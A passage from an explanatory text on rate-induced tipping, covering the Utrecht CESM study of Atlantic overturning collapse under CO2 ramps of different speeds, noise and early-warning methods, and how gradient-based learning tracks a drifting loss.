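The most detailed test so far, from Utrecht University, is *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change* (van Westen, Börner and Dijkstra, *Nature Climate Change*, August 2026). It used the Community Earth System Model (CESM), which simulates the ocean, atmosphere, land and sea ice together.

The simulations started from a preindustrial climate with an extra 0.45 sverdrups (Sv, million cubic metres per second) of fresh water flowing into the North Atlantic. With preindustrial carbon dioxide, the model loses its strong circulation in a fold at about 0.5 Sv. The strong state still exists at 0.45 Sv, as a 500-year run with the freshwater flow fixed confirmed. Carbon dioxide then rose linearly from 284.7 ppm to 4.07 times that level, about 1,160 ppm, at three different speeds, while the extra fresh water stayed constant.

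| Carbon dioxide growth (ppm per year) | Length of run (years) | Circulation | Warming when the collapse began |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,750 | stays strong up to 5.5 °C | – |
| 2.5 | 350 | collapses | 2.02 °C |
| 5 | 175 | collapses | 1.99 °C |

For comparison, carbon dioxide in the real atmosphere rose by an average of 2.6 ppm a year between 2015 and 2025.

The onset of collapse needs a definition because a weakening circulation doesn't collapse at one obvious moment. Cooling and evaporation normally make the surface water between 40 and 65 degrees north denser. Van Westen and colleagues date the onset to when the combined effect of heat and fresh water at the surface, averaged over 11 years, starts to make this water less dense.

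The two fast runs began to collapse at almost the same warming, although one ramp was twice as fast as the other. This is compatible with rate-induced tipping, because far above the critical rate, extra speed makes little difference to the level at which the system tips. In the one-variable model with $\mu = 1$, a steadily drifting input has risen by 2.3 when the system crosses the threshold if the drift is five times the critical rate, and by 2.1 if it is ten times. The two fast runs on their own would also look like evidence for a fixed threshold at 2 °C, which only the slow run contradicts.

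The Utrecht team added the fast ramps during peer review. According to the journal's *Peer Review File* (2026), which contains reports by Anastasia Romanou and two anonymous reviewers, the first version compared the slow ramp with standard emission scenarios. In those runs the circulation recovered under low emissions (RCP2.6) and collapsed under intermediate and high emissions (RCP4.5 and RCP8.5). One anonymous reviewer objected that the scenarios differ from the slow ramp not only in speed but also in the levels they reach and in their changes to methane and aerosols, which can affect the circulation separately. The reviewer proposed a faster ramp to the same final level as the slow one, and the team ran two.

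The same reviewer noticed that the collapse begins at 2.78 °C in the high-emission scenario and at 2.19 °C in the intermediate one, although you would expect faster forcing to cause a collapse at lower warming. Van Westen and colleagues replied that the reason isn't entirely clear but is most likely the different mix of gases and aerosols in the two scenarios.

### Why the slow run stays strong

Surface water in the North Atlantic sinks and joins the deep southward flow once it is dense enough. Warming makes the surface water less dense, but it can still sink if the density of the deep layer falls at the same pace. In the slow run, both densities fell together and surface water kept sinking.

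In the fast runs, the surface water became lighter first and the route closed. Van Westen and colleagues estimate how much water the surface can supply to the deep flow. In the runs that collapse, this estimate falls to nearly zero about 100 years before the circulation drops below 5 Sv, so the current keeps flowing for decades after its supply has nearly stopped.

Evaporation also helped in the slow run. The Atlantic already loses more water by evaporation than it gains from rain, and the difference grew as the climate warmed. Winds carried part of the extra moisture to other oceans, so the Atlantic's water became saltier and denser. Over most of the basin, the surface gained 0.069 Sv less fresh water for each degree of warming.

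Sea ice prevents the air from cooling the ocean, and ice that drifts south from around Greenland releases fresh water when it melts in spring. As the climate warmed slowly, the ice retreated and both effects weakened. At the start of the slow run, ice covered much of the Labrador Sea, between Canada and Greenland, and prevented deep mixing there. Mixing began around year 770, and the circulation, which had started at only about 13 Sv, strengthened by about 3 Sv soon afterwards. Van Westen and colleagues told the reviewers that in the fast runs, the sea ice between 40 and 65 degrees north temporarily expanded instead.

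These processes take time because the climate has to warm before evaporation increases, and the extra salt then has to travel down into the deep flow and along the whole Atlantic. At the southern end of the basin, the salt signal became pronounced only after about year 700, long after the fast runs had ended. In those runs, fresh water accumulated in the northern upper ocean, and the salt-advection feedback weakened the circulation further. Hankel (2024), in *The effect of CO2 ramping rate on the transient weakening*, had already pointed out that slow stabilising feedbacks should make the circulation sensitive to the speed of change. In terms of the lag formula, these feedbacks make the ocean return slowly, so a modest speed is enough to produce a large lag.

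The collapse in CESM had a different trigger from the one in Schmittner and Stocker's model, where extra fresh water from the atmosphere stopped the sinking. In CESM, slightly less fresh water entered through the surface before the collapse, so van Westen and colleagues conclude that heat started it. Both models tip when warming is fast, but because the triggers differ, the critical rates probably do too.

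### Does the stable state really persist?

You can attribute the tipping in the fast runs to their speed only if you know that a strong circulation remains stable at every carbon dioxide level they passed through. The direct way to check is to stop the rise at several levels and run the model for centuries with carbon dioxide fixed. The Utrecht team had done the equivalent with fresh water under preindustrial conditions, but for raised carbon dioxide they rely on the slow ramp.

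A run that appears to track a stable state during a slow ramp doesn't prove that the state exists all along the path, because the slow-change guarantee assumes that it does. A system can linger after its stable state has disappeared, much as the one-variable model did just above its critical rate.

At 2 °C, the circulation is unlikely to have been lingering in a strong state that had already disappeared. The slow run reached that level around year 500 and continued for more than 1,200 years, whereas a collapse caused by added fresh water takes about a century in this model. The planet's energy balance also makes lingering less likely. In the slow run, the Earth absorbed about 0.5 watts per square metre more than it emitted, and this surplus stayed steady, whereas it kept growing in the fast runs. The evidence is weaker near the end of the slow run, because if the strong state had disappeared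 at 5.3 °C, the run could have finished before the collapse became visible.

A second gap is that the fast ramps end when carbon dioxide reaches its maximum, so they don't show what the circulation does afterwards. The emission scenarios continue with greenhouse gases fixed from 2100, and the circulation is still very weak in 2500. Van Westen and colleagues say that it might recover later, as it has in other models, so they write of a "collapse" and avoid the term "tipping point". If it did recover, the tipping would be reversible, like the compost bomb, but that would make little difference to people living through several centuries of weak circulation.

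A full analysis of the stable states of CESM would take too much computation, so the study uses a simpler model that divides the Atlantic into five boxes of water. The stable states of this model can be calculated directly. The external input is the warming of the air over the northern box. The strong circulation exists only if the flow of fresh water into the northern Atlantic, $E_A$, is below a limit, which falls from 0.486 Sv without warming to 0.342 Sv when the air has warmed by 5 °C.

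With $E_A$ fixed at 0.45 Sv, the strong state disappears before the warming reaches 5 °C and the circulation collapses at any speed. This is ordinary bifurcation-induced tipping, and it disagrees with the slow CESM run. So van Westen and colleagues let the flow of fresh water decline as the northern ocean warms:

$$E_A = 0.45 - \gamma\,\Delta T ,$$

where $\Delta T$ is the warming of the water and $\gamma$ is the decline per degree. With $\gamma = 0.04$, the water eventually warms by 3.17 °C, which lowers the flow to 0.32 Sv, just under the limit. The strong state survives, and the circulation tracks it if the air warms by 0.01 °C a year. At 0.05 °C a year it collapses.

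This happens because the water warms later than the air. The water has to warm by at least 2.7 °C to bring the flow under 0.342 Sv. It has 500 years to do so before the air reaches 5 °C with slow warming, but only 100 years with fast warming. With fast warming, the flow is therefore temporarily above the limit for that air temperature.

Whether this tipping is rate-induced therefore depends on what you count as the external input. If you count only the air temperature, a stable strong state exists at every level, and the tipping is rate-induced. If you count the flow of fresh water too, the system crosses a fold, and the tipping looks bifurcation-induced. The first choice is the natural one here, because people influence the warming while the ocean and atmosphere determine the flow. Van Westen and colleagues acknowledge that their case is more complicated than the textbook one, in which the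 inputs are purely external.

However, the box model can't establish what happens in CESM. The anonymous reviewer who had asked for a faster ramp objected that the box model prescribes a stabilising flow, so it illustrates rate-induced tipping without capturing the density changes that keep CESM stable. The reviewer found this part much more effective after the revision. The box model does show that one process in CESM, the smaller supply of fresh water in a warmer ocean, is enough to produce a critical rate.

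A model between the two in complexity gives further support. In *Rate-dependent Tipping of the AMOC under CO2 increase*, Terpstra, Falkena and colleagues (2026) report that the circulation collapses when carbon dioxide grows by 2% a year to seven or more times its preindustrial level, even though a stable equilibrium exists at those levels. They also work at Utrecht, so the support comes from a different model but not a separate group. These levels are also far above the one at which the fast CESM runs collapsed.

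### The added fresh water

All three ramps depend on the extra 0.45 Sv, which is an enormous amount, since 0.5 Sv is about 65 times the current melt from Greenland. Van Westen and colleagues treat it as a correction for model errors that make the circulation too stable, not as a forecast of meltwater. They think the real circulation is closer to a fold than it is in the uncorrected model.

Under intermediate emissions, the circulation collapses with a correction of 0.45 Sv of extra fresh water but recovers with 0.18 Sv. The team told the reviewers that without any extra fresh water, the circulation in this model hasn't collapsed in several warming experiments. So the critical rate depends strongly on how much fresh water the researchers chose to add, and nobody knows precisely what that amount should be for the real Atlantic.

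In the slow run, the circulation survived 5.5 °C of warming even though it began only 0.05 Sv from the fold. A circulation that starts further from the fold would presumably also survive such a slow change, at least in this model.

Other models might behave differently because they represent sea ice and deep mixing differently. Romanou noted in her review that the circulation can collapse in some of them with much less added fresh water, or none. van Westen and colleagues looked for saltier deep water, their sign of growing stability, in other climate models under scenarios where the circulation stays strong. Most show it, but the changes are small, and in one model the deep water becomes fresher. These results give the stabilising mechanism some support, but testing the critical rate would require slow and fast ramps in those models too.

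### Where the figure of 0.3 °C per decade comes from

Press accounts of the study gave a critical speed of warming. SciTechDaily reported that the team estimates it at around 0.3 °C per decade, a pace the world is already approaching. The paper contains a figure of 0.29 °C per decade, but it doesn't come from the three ramps.

In earlier work with other climate models, van Westen and colleagues found that a collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation could begin at about 2.5 °C of warming, around the year 2060. The world is now close to 1.5 °C, so reaching 2.5 °C by then means warming by one more degree in about 35 years, or 0.29 °C per decade. They write that a collapse on this schedule would imply a critical rate of that size.

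That is the warming rate in a scenario that ends in collapse. Locating a critical rate also requires a slower run in which the circulation does not collapse. The same calculation for the paper's intermediate scenario, in which the collapse begins around 2110 at 2.19 °C, would give only about 0.08 °C per decade.

The ramps provide a better estimate for CESM. The fastest one warmed the planet by 2.95 °C per century, or about 0.3 °C per decade, until carbon dioxide had doubled. But the middle ramp also caused a collapse, and it warmed the planet more slowly, taking 114 years to double carbon dioxide. The paper doesn't give its rate of warming, but slower ramps were warmer at the point of doubling, which puts the middle one's warming by then between 1.7 and 2.2 °C, or 0.15 to 0.2 °C per decade. The slow ramp, which the circulation survived, warmed the planet by 0.04 °C per decade over the same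 range of carbon dioxide.

In this model, with its added fresh water, the critical rate for a steady rise therefore lies between about 0.04 and 0.2 °C per decade. The range is wide because there are no ramps between 0.5 and 2.5 ppm a year. There is also only one run at each speed, so the ramps can't show how much chaotic variability blurs the boundary. Using 0.3 °C per decade as a safe limit would wrongly class the middle ramp as safe.

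Jenny Mecking, an oceanographer who has published with van Westen on the collapse of the circulation, cautioned in Live Science's *The pace of climate change matters more than overall heat* that a single study can't set bounds on the safe rate of warming. Van Westen and colleagues suggest replacing the temperature threshold with a warming-rate threshold, but its value would depend on the background climate and the strength of the stabilising processes. They prefer to monitor physical indicators such as the effect of heat and fresh water on the density of surface water.

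### Fixed thresholds and temporary overshoot

The usual estimate of the circulation's tipping threshold is 4 °C of global warming, with a range of 1.4 to 8 °C (Armstrong McKay et al., 2022). If the rate of warming can tip the circulation, some of that range may reflect how fast the climate warmed in the underlying studies. In *Radiative Forcing Path Dependent Temperature Thresholds for AMOC Tipping*, van Westen, Börner and Dijkstra (2026) contrast the Global Tipping Points Report, in which the risk begins at 1.5 °C, with models in which the circulation stays strong at four times the preindustrial carbon dioxide concentration. Both can be right if the report's figure applies to warming over decades and the model results apply to warming over many centuries.

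Romanou would instead say that there is still a critical threshold, but that its value depends on the warming rate. For the next few decades the two descriptions lead to much the same advice, because the range of plausible warming rates is narrow. Van Westen and colleagues agree that a warming level remains useful over such periods. It becomes less useful if warming slows, because a level that is dangerous at today's pace may be harmless at a tenth of that pace.

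The rate of warming matters for plans that let the temperature exceed a target temporarily. In the CESM runs, the circulation collapses when warming reaches 2.5 °C over about a century, but not when it takes six or seven centuries. If collapse depended only on a fixed threshold at 4 °C, both cases would be safe. Two overshoots with the same peak can therefore carry different risks, and delaying emission cuts makes the rise faster as well as higher.

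None of the three ramps includes a later decline. The closest case is the low-emission scenario, in which the forcing peaks and then declines, warming stays below 2 °C and the circulation recovers. The supply of sinking water fails about a century before the circulation becomes very weak. These runs don't show whether, after a larger overshoot, cooling during that century would restore the circulation or come too late. Cooling too quickly could in principle also cause tipping, as a fast reversal can in simpler models.

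## A noisy ramp: how random disturbance changes the critical rate, and whether tipping can be predicted

In the steadily drifting one-variable model, the system tracks its moving stable state at 99% of the critical rate and tips at 101%. Real systems are also subject to random disturbances, such as weather or the molecular collisions that jostle a bead in an optical trap. These can push a system over the threshold at a rate that would otherwise be safe. A smaller push is enough when the system already lags behind its stable state.

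To include them, add a noise term to the equation in the moving coordinate $y$:

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = y^2 - \mu + r + \sqrt{2D}\,\xi(t) .$$

Here $\xi(t)$ is white noise, a stream of random pushes that don't depend on earlier ones, and $D$ sets their strength. Without noise, the system settles at $y = -\sqrt{\mu - r}$ and escapes only if it starts above $+\sqrt{\mu - r}$. You can picture it as a ball rolling through honey over a landscape of height $(\mu - r)y - y^3/3$. The ball rests in a hollow, and to escape it has to climb a barrier of height

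$$\Delta U = \tfrac43(\mu - r)^{3/2} .$$

A drift at three quarters of the critical rate cuts this barrier to one eighth, because the distance from the hollow to the top halves and the slope between them falls to a quarter.

If the noise is weak compared with the barrier, a formula named after the physicist Hendrik Kramers gives the probability of escape per unit of time:

$$\kappa \approx \frac{\sqrt{\mu - r}}{\pi}\,e^{-\Delta U/D} .$$

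The average wait for an escape grows exponentially with the height of the barrier, so a moderate change in the drift has an enormous effect on it. With $\mu = 1$ and $D = 0.05$, the wait is about a trillion time units without drift and about 180 at $r = 0.75$.

The probability of tipping within a time $T$ is $1 - e^{-\kappa T}$. For the same noise and a drift that lasts 100 time units, it is about 0.2% at $r = 0.5$, 2% at 0.6, 20% at 0.7 and 70% at 0.8. All of these rates are below the noise-free critical rate of 1. Doubling $D$ raises the probability at $r = 0.5$ from 0.2% to 18%.

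So noise replaces the sharp critical rate with a range of rates over which tipping becomes steadily more likely. The duration matters too, because a noisy system eventually tips at any rate, including zero. In this example, the fastest drift that keeps the risk of tipping to 1% is about 0.56 over 100 time units but only 0.40 over 10,000. A critical rate for a noisy system therefore has to be given together with the duration and the accepted risk.

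### Noise during a ramp that stops

Ritchie and Sieber calculated the probability of tipping for the smooth shift that speeds up and then slows down. They set $\mu = 1$, fixed the size of the shift at 6 and varied the rate parameter $\rho$ and the noise. For each combination, they simulated many runs from the stable state and counted the share that ran away. The share was small when both the rate and the noise were low, and about 70% at the noise-free critical rate of $\rho = 1/6$ with $D = 0.2$.

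With very weak noise, the system would tip about half the time at the critical rate. Without noise, it would end exactly on the threshold, so small random pushes are equally likely to leave it on either side.

Simulating every case is slow, so they also looked for a formula. Kramers's formula fails during the fastest part of the shift. In the earlier example with $\rho = 0.14$, the input briefly exceeds the steady-drift limit. While it does, the barrier above doesn't exist, even though the noise-free system still tracks.

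Ritchie and Sieber therefore measure the barrier from the path of the noise-free system instead of from a resting point. They surround this path with a strip 3 units wide and follow the cloud of possible states inside it, using the Fokker–Planck equation, which describes how such a cloud moves and spreads. Whatever leaks out of the strip counts as tipped. The cloud is a sum of basic shapes, called modes, that each decay at their own rate. The slowest one gives

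$$P \approx 1 - \exp\left(\int \gamma_1(t)\,dt\right),$$

where $\gamma_1$ is negative and its size is the rate of leakage at each moment.

This estimate assumes that the cloud takes on its new shape immediately as the ramp speeds up. In the example at $\rho = 0.14$, it overestimates leakage when the ramp is fastest and underestimates it afterwards. Three modes together match the simulations well, except for weak noise near $\rho = 0.14$. A simpler formula, based on a constant flow over the barrier, underestimates the risk once it exceeds about 20%.

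None of the formulas is reliable above $\rho \approx 0.14$, or 84% of the critical rate. Above that rate, even the noise-free path passes the halfway point between the stable state and the threshold, where neighbouring paths start to move apart. The most dangerous rates below the critical one therefore still require simulation.

The analysis also indicates that noise and speed matter jointly when $D$ is of the order of $\varepsilon^{3/2}$, where $\varepsilon$ is again the peak speed divided by the size of the shift. At $\rho = 0.14$, $\varepsilon^{3/2}$ is about 0.1. Much weaker noise rarely tips a system that would otherwise track, while much stronger noise can tip it at any time, even before the ramp begins. In the ocean models, chaotic fluctuations similarly blur the boundary between tracking and tipping.

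### Variance and autocorrelation as warning signs

If the equations are unknown, the probability has to be estimated from observations. Researchers usually look for rising variance and rising autocorrelation, which is the correlation between successive measurements. *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviews these methods and attributes both signs to a falling recovery rate. If disturbances die away at a rate $k$, measurements taken a time $\Delta t$ apart have a correlation of $e^{-k\Delta t}$. With the noise used here, the variance is $D/k$. Near an ordinary fold, $k$ approaches zero, which is called *critical slowing down*, so the variance grows and the correlation approaches 1.

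The frozen one-variable model never slows down, since its recovery rate is always $2\sqrt\mu$. Ashwin and colleagues accordingly saw no reason to expect these signs before rate-induced tipping. But a drifting system lags behind the frozen stable state, at a point where the recovery rate is

$$k = 2\sqrt{\mu - r} .$$

At three quarters of the critical rate, disturbances take twice as long to die away and the variance is twice as large. At 99%, both are ten times as large. Ritchie and Sieber had already found, in *Early-warning indicators for rate-induced tipping*, that the decay time and the variance both increase in the ramped model before it comes closest to its critical rate.

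Under steady drift, the two signs rise after the drift begins and then level off. They keep rising only if the drift accelerates. A record that starts when the drift is already under way would show a high but constant variance, with no earlier value to compare it with.

A short ramp may give no usable warning. Disturbances persist for a time of about $1/k$, so a record of length $T$ contains only about $kT$ independent readings. Estimating a variance to within 30% takes around 20 independent readings, which means 20 time units when $\mu = 1$ and $r = 0.75$. But a shift of size 3 at its critical rate completes its middle four-fifths in 1.1 time units, so the system has tipped or recovered long before anyone could measure the change. The same part of a shift of size 100, at its critical rate, takes about 108 time units, which is long enough to estimate the variance.

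False alarms are also likely. Any fast ramp increases the lag and lowers the recovery rate, so the signs appear whether or not the system later tips. Ritchie and Sieber point out that testing indicators on past collapses introduces a bias, because researchers choose those records knowing that the system tipped. Such tests can't measure how often the signs appear without tipping.

### A neural network that predicts individual runs

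In *Deep learning for predicting rate-induced tipping*, Huang, Bathiany and colleagues (2024) tried to tell apart runs with the same ramp but different noise. The work comes from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research and the Technical University of Munich, with Ashwin as a co-author.

Huang and colleagues simulated the one-variable model, the moving cycle and the compost bomb. In the one-variable model, the input rose by 3 at a rate parameter of 1.25, or 94% of the noise-free critical rate, with weak noise of $D = 0.008$. About 37% of the runs tipped. From these simulations, they took 60,000 runs that tipped and 60,000 that did not. They cut off each tipping run when it left the range of all safe runs, and cut off the safe runs at matching times.

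The usual signs did not separate the two groups. The average variance rose in both groups, with substantially overlapping ranges, and the autocorrelations were indistinguishable. The other two systems gave the same result.

Huang and colleagues then trained a small convolutional network, a type of neural network that searches a series for local patterns, to output the probability that a run will tip. They trained a separate network for each lead time and kept 12,000 runs for testing. Accuracy was 60% to 95% between 100 and 10 time steps before tipping, compared with 50% for guessing.

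One step is 0.01 time units and the model's recovery time is 0.5. The lead times therefore range from two recovery times down to a fifth of one, and accuracy is high only at the shortest lead times. The average outputs for the two groups differ detectably up to 290 steps ahead, but the groups are so large that a statistical test can detect a difference too small to help predict the outcome of a single run.

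An analysis of the network showed that it relied mostly on the most recent data points. In the one-variable model, it also gave weight to the period when the input moved fastest. Huang and colleagues suggest that the network measures how far the system is from equilibrium. That is plausible, because in this model the probability of tipping depends only on the current state and the stage of the ramp. A simple rule that raises an alarm when the state is unusually far above its expected path would be a more demanding baseline than variance or autocorrelation. Without that comparison, it is hard to say how much the network contributes.

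Huang (2025) also notes that these networks work only at fixed lead times. In practice, you would have to choose the network for the right lead time without knowing when, or whether, the system will tip. The accuracy figures also come from equal numbers of tipping and safe runs. If a predictor is right 90% of the time for each group but only 5% of runs tip, about two thirds of its alarms will be false.

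### A warning from prediction errors

*Koopman Early Warning Signals for Bifurcation and Rate-Induced Tipping* (Nathaniel, Roesch and colleagues, August 2026) proposes a method that doesn't need labelled examples of tipping. It uses the *Koopman operator*, which describes how functions of the state, such as its square, change on average from one step to the next. The operator is linear even when the system is not, so you can estimate it from data by fitting a linear rule.

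The method fits such a rule within a sliding window, keeps only its main components and measures their error in predicting the next step. A rise in this error, called the *residual*, is the warning. For rate-induced tipping, the rule also includes the external input, a version Nathaniel and colleagues call "control-aware".

The link to tipping comes from the way the lag changes in one step:

$$\text{new lag} = J \times \text{old lag} + \text{shift of the stable state} + \text{remainder},$$

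where both lags are measured from the stable state of the moment and $J$ gives the share of the lag that survives one step of recovery. If the fitted rule captures the recovery but misses part of the shift, the missed part raises the residual. Nathaniel and colleagues prove a lower bound on the residual from this effect, less an allowance for the part of the remainder that the rule also misses.

The bound doesn't guarantee a warning. In one counterexample, the input rises steadily and a linear system follows it. Raising the input faster can make the lag as large as you like, but the residual stays at zero because the fitted rule describes the system perfectly. Noise or a poor choice of functions can also raise the residual when there is no danger.

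They tested the method on the one-variable model, the moving cycle and a box model of the Atlantic overturning circulation. They scored each warning signal by the probability that it is stronger in a randomly chosen run that tips than in a randomly chosen run that does not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The control-aware residual scored higher than variance and autocorrelation in all three rate-induced tests.

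But the comparison favours the new method. In contrast to the Potsdam study, the tipping and safe runs had different ramps:

| System | Rate in tipping runs | Rate in safe runs |
|---|---|---|
| One-variable model | 1.25 | 0.625 |
| Moving cycle | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Atlantic box model | 0.017 | 0.005 |

The speed of the input alone would have separated the groups perfectly. The control-aware residual includes the input, whereas variance and autocorrelation don't. The high scores may therefore partly reflect the speed of the ramp rather than an approaching loss of tracking.

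An analysis of ten runs of a NASA climate model avoids this problem because all ten follow the same emissions scenario. The circulation became very weak in two runs and stayed strong or recovered in the other eight. The residual rose more in those two, with a marked increase around 2150. Nathaniel and colleagues used the flow of sea ice through the Denmark Strait as the input, which an earlier study of the same runs had linked to the weakening. Some other inputs separated the runs less clearly. Because the circulation became very weak in only two runs and the input was chosen partly in hindsight, the analysis demonstrates the method more than it tests whether the method can predict tipping.

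### Systems the methods have not met

Huang and colleagues tested their networks on unfamiliar data. Networks trained on the one-variable model at a rate of 1.25 also worked at other rates between 0.9 and 1.9. The compost bomb gave similar results. For the moving cycle, networks trained at one rate were accurate mainly at nearby rates, but adding examples from the other two systems to the training data improved them considerably. Networks trained on one system also had some skill on the other two. All three systems are small simulations with simple noise, however, and the study includes no measured data.

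Sevinchan, Roesch and colleagues (2026), in *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems*, write that existing deep-learning classifiers don't extrapolate beyond their training data. They compare their own predictor, TipPFN, with baselines that include the Potsdam networks, and report that TipPFN warns earlier and more accurately on average across 14 systems. They trained TipPFN on about a million simulated tasks, all based on bifurcation-induced tipping, and then tested it on other kinds of tipping as well.

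TipPFN estimates how far the input is from its critical level. A purely rate-induced case has no such level, so a good score there would mean the output is a useful alarm, even though it no longer measures the distance it was trained to estimate. An average over 14 mixed systems also doesn't show how well any of the methods handles rate-induced tipping. Four people worked on both TipPFN and the Koopman method, so the two papers are not independent.

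The Koopman method fits each record separately, so it does not depend on a training set of tipping events. It still requires choices about the functions, the number of components and the input, and Nathaniel and colleagues did not use the same settings throughout. In the Atlantic box model, the residual rises faster in tipping runs than in safe ones, but they acknowledge a more basic difficulty, that a rise is hard to interpret without safe runs for comparison. The real Atlantic has only one run. The Potsdam group has also turned to this circulation, in Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), *Probabilistic anticipation of AMOC transitions under critical forcing magnitudes and rates*.

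### Evidence from the laboratory

Nathaniel and colleagues also applied their method to five measured records, three of them from laboratories. In one, cyanobacteria grew under slowly increasing light for about 29 days. In another, the airflow through an artificial pair of vocal folds increased until they began to vibrate. The third followed the energy supply of plant cells as they ran out of oxygen. The residual gave useful signals in these records, and sometimes an earlier warning than variance did. But each record covers only one course of events, and Nathaniel and colleagues do not present any of them as rate-induced tipping. To show that the speed of a change caused the tipping, you would need to repeat the same change at several speeds.

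Tony and colleagues did an experiment of this kind in 2017, described in *Experimental investigation on preconditioned rate induced tipping in a thermoacoustic system*. In a thermoacoustic system, a heat source and sound waves can reinforce each other until a quiet tube hums loudly. The researchers put the system into a chosen initial state and then changed one of its operating parameters. The system tipped when they changed the parameter faster than a critical rate, which depended on the initial state.

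The critical rate of the one-variable model also depends on where the system starts. "Preconditioned" in the title means that this starting state was prepared. The experiment is therefore evidence that speed can decide what happens to an already disturbed system. This is a weaker claim than saying that speed alone can dislodge a system at rest.

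## Learning algorithms that follow a changing loss

Anyone training a neural network can repeat the same change at several speeds. The network's behaviour depends on its *weights*, which are adjustable numbers. A large network has billions of them. Training changes the weights step by step to reduce the *loss*, a measure of how badly the network does on its training data. If the data change during training, the loss changes too, and the weights have to follow.

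The vocabulary of tipping carries over. The weights are the state, and the distribution of the data is the external input. With the data fixed, weights near a local minimum of the loss move towards it, so the minimum is a stable state. When the data change, it becomes a moving stable state. If the training steps are small, the weights $\theta$ approximately obey

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta, \lambda(t)) ,$$

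where $L$ is the loss, $\lambda$ describes the data, and the gradient $\nabla_\theta L$ points uphill. The *learning rate* $\eta$ sets how fast the weights respond.

Theories of training often keep $\lambda$ fixed. For example, *Why Neural Network Can Discover Symbolic Structures with Gradient-based Training* (2025) assumes a fixed loss, warns that the minimum may drift if the data keep changing, and leaves that case to future work.

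### Learning speed and critical drift

The one-variable model becomes a learning problem if its right side is the downhill slope of a loss, multiplied by $\eta$:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \eta\left[(x+\lambda)^2 - \mu\right] .$$

If the data drift at a constant speed $r$, the lag stays constant only if $y^2 = \mu - r/\eta$, where $y = x + \lambda$ as before. The critical drift speed is therefore $\eta\mu$. Only the ratio $r/\eta$ matters, so halving the learning rate has the same effect as doubling the speed of the data. For the smooth shift that eventually stops, the critical rate is also $\eta$ times its earlier value.

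A similar rule holds for any one-weight loss that slides without changing shape. The critical drift is the learning rate times the steepest slope between the minimum and the threshold. The program that looked for a sliding square root follows this rule, so doubling its learning rate would double its limit of 0.0044 per step.

Slower learning therefore makes tracking harder. A low learning rate keeps the weights close to their old values, but this helps only if those values still lie in the right basin when the data settle. Many training runs lower the learning rate towards the end. If they cut it to a tenth, the critical drift also falls to a tenth, so a change in the data that was harmless early in training could cause tipping later.

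Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov (2024) show in *Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?* that a wide class of learning rules, not just plain gradient descent, amounts to moving downhill at different speeds in different directions, even when the loss depends on time. However, they assume that the loss keeps falling on average. A network that follows steady drift at a constant lag has a constant loss, so their result doesn't cover it.

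### Escaping from a poor minimum

Tipping can be useful if the minimum that the system loses is a poor one. Ding, Lavaei and Arcak (2019), in *Time-variation in online nonconvex optimization enables escaping from spurious local minima*, study this for problems such as running a power grid, where the best settings change with demand. An operator solves a new problem every few minutes but doesn't want the settings to jump. So each time, the operator minimises the current cost $f$ plus a penalty for moving away from the previous solution, $x_{\text{old}}$:

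$$f(x) + \frac{\alpha}{2h}\,\|x - x_{\text{old}}\|^2 ,$$

where $h$ is the time since the previous problem. As $h$ shrinks, the solution approaches the flow $dx/dt = -\frac{1}{\alpha}\nabla f$. The regularization parameter $\alpha$, which Ding and colleagues call *inertia*, therefore acts as the inverse of a learning rate. A large $\alpha$ makes the solution respond slowly.

Their tracking condition applies in any number of dimensions. Let $e$ be the displacement from the moving minimum, and suppose that the slope always pulls back with at least a certain strength $c$ per unit of distance, up to a distance $R$:

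$$\nabla f \cdot e \;\ge\; c\,\|e\|^2 \quad \text{for } \|e\| \le R .$$

If the minimum never moves faster than $v$, a solution that starts within $R$ of it stays within $R$ as long as

$$\alpha \le \frac{cR}{v} .$$

The lag eventually shrinks to at most $\alpha v/c$. This is the lag formula $v/k$ again, with a recovery rate of $k = c/\alpha$.

In the one-variable model, the condition gives the exact critical drift. The pull per unit of distance weakens further out, so $c = 2\sqrt\mu - R$. The product $cR$ is largest at $R = \sqrt\mu$, where it equals $\mu$, so the condition becomes $v \le \mu/\alpha$.

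For their worked example, Ding and colleagues slide the function

$$\bar f(y) = \tfrac14y^4 + \tfrac23y^3 - \tfrac12y^2 - 2y$$

back and forth by $b\sin t$. It has a poor minimum at $y = -2$, a threshold at $-1$ and the global minimum at $1$. The steepest slope that holds a solution in the poor minimum is 0.63, compared with 2.11 for the good one. By the slope rule, the critical speeds are these numbers divided by $\alpha$. All four runs start in the poor minimum.

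| $\alpha$ | Top speed of the minima, $b$ | Critical speed, poor minimum | Critical speed, good minimum | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 6.3 | 21 | stays with the poor minimum |
| 0.1 | 10 | 6.3 | 21 | moves to the good minimum |
| 0.3 | 5 | 2.1 | 7.0 | moves to the good minimum |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.8 | 2.6 | tracks neither |

Both minima exist at every moment, and their basins never change shape. The solution leaves the poor minimum only because the function slides too fast, so this is rate-induced tipping. While the function moves left, the solution falls behind on the right, crosses the threshold and ends up in the basin of the good minimum.

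Ding and colleagues also prove that such an escape must happen if the motion makes the good minimum attract solutions from around the poor one for long enough for them to cross. Afterwards, $\alpha$ must be small enough for the solution to track its new minimum. They suggest starting with a large $\alpha$ to leave poor minima and then reducing it.

This also worked on harder problems. A power-grid problem using Californian electricity demand from August 2019 had 16 local minima at the start, and solutions from all 16 converged to the best one. In another test, on a function with many shallow minima, all 1,000 random starts ended at the global minimum. The team built on *On the Absence of Spurious Local Trajectories in Time-varying Nonconvex Optimization* (Fattahi, Josz and colleagues, 2019), which described the effect with a differential equation but, according to Ding and colleagues, lacked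 conditions that guarantee it.

The critical speed for a minimum depends only on the slopes around it, not on the loss there. A low minimum with long, gentle slopes can therefore have a lower critical speed than a higher minimum with steep sides. Drift at a rate between these two speeds would dislodge the weights from the lower minimum but not from the higher one.

### Adapting a classifier in stages

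*Self-training* is a way to adapt a classifier to data that have changed since it was trained, when nobody has labelled the new data. The classifier labels the new data itself and then trains on those labels. Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, compare doing this in one jump with doing it in stages. *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2022) credits them with the first theoretical guarantee for the gradual method.

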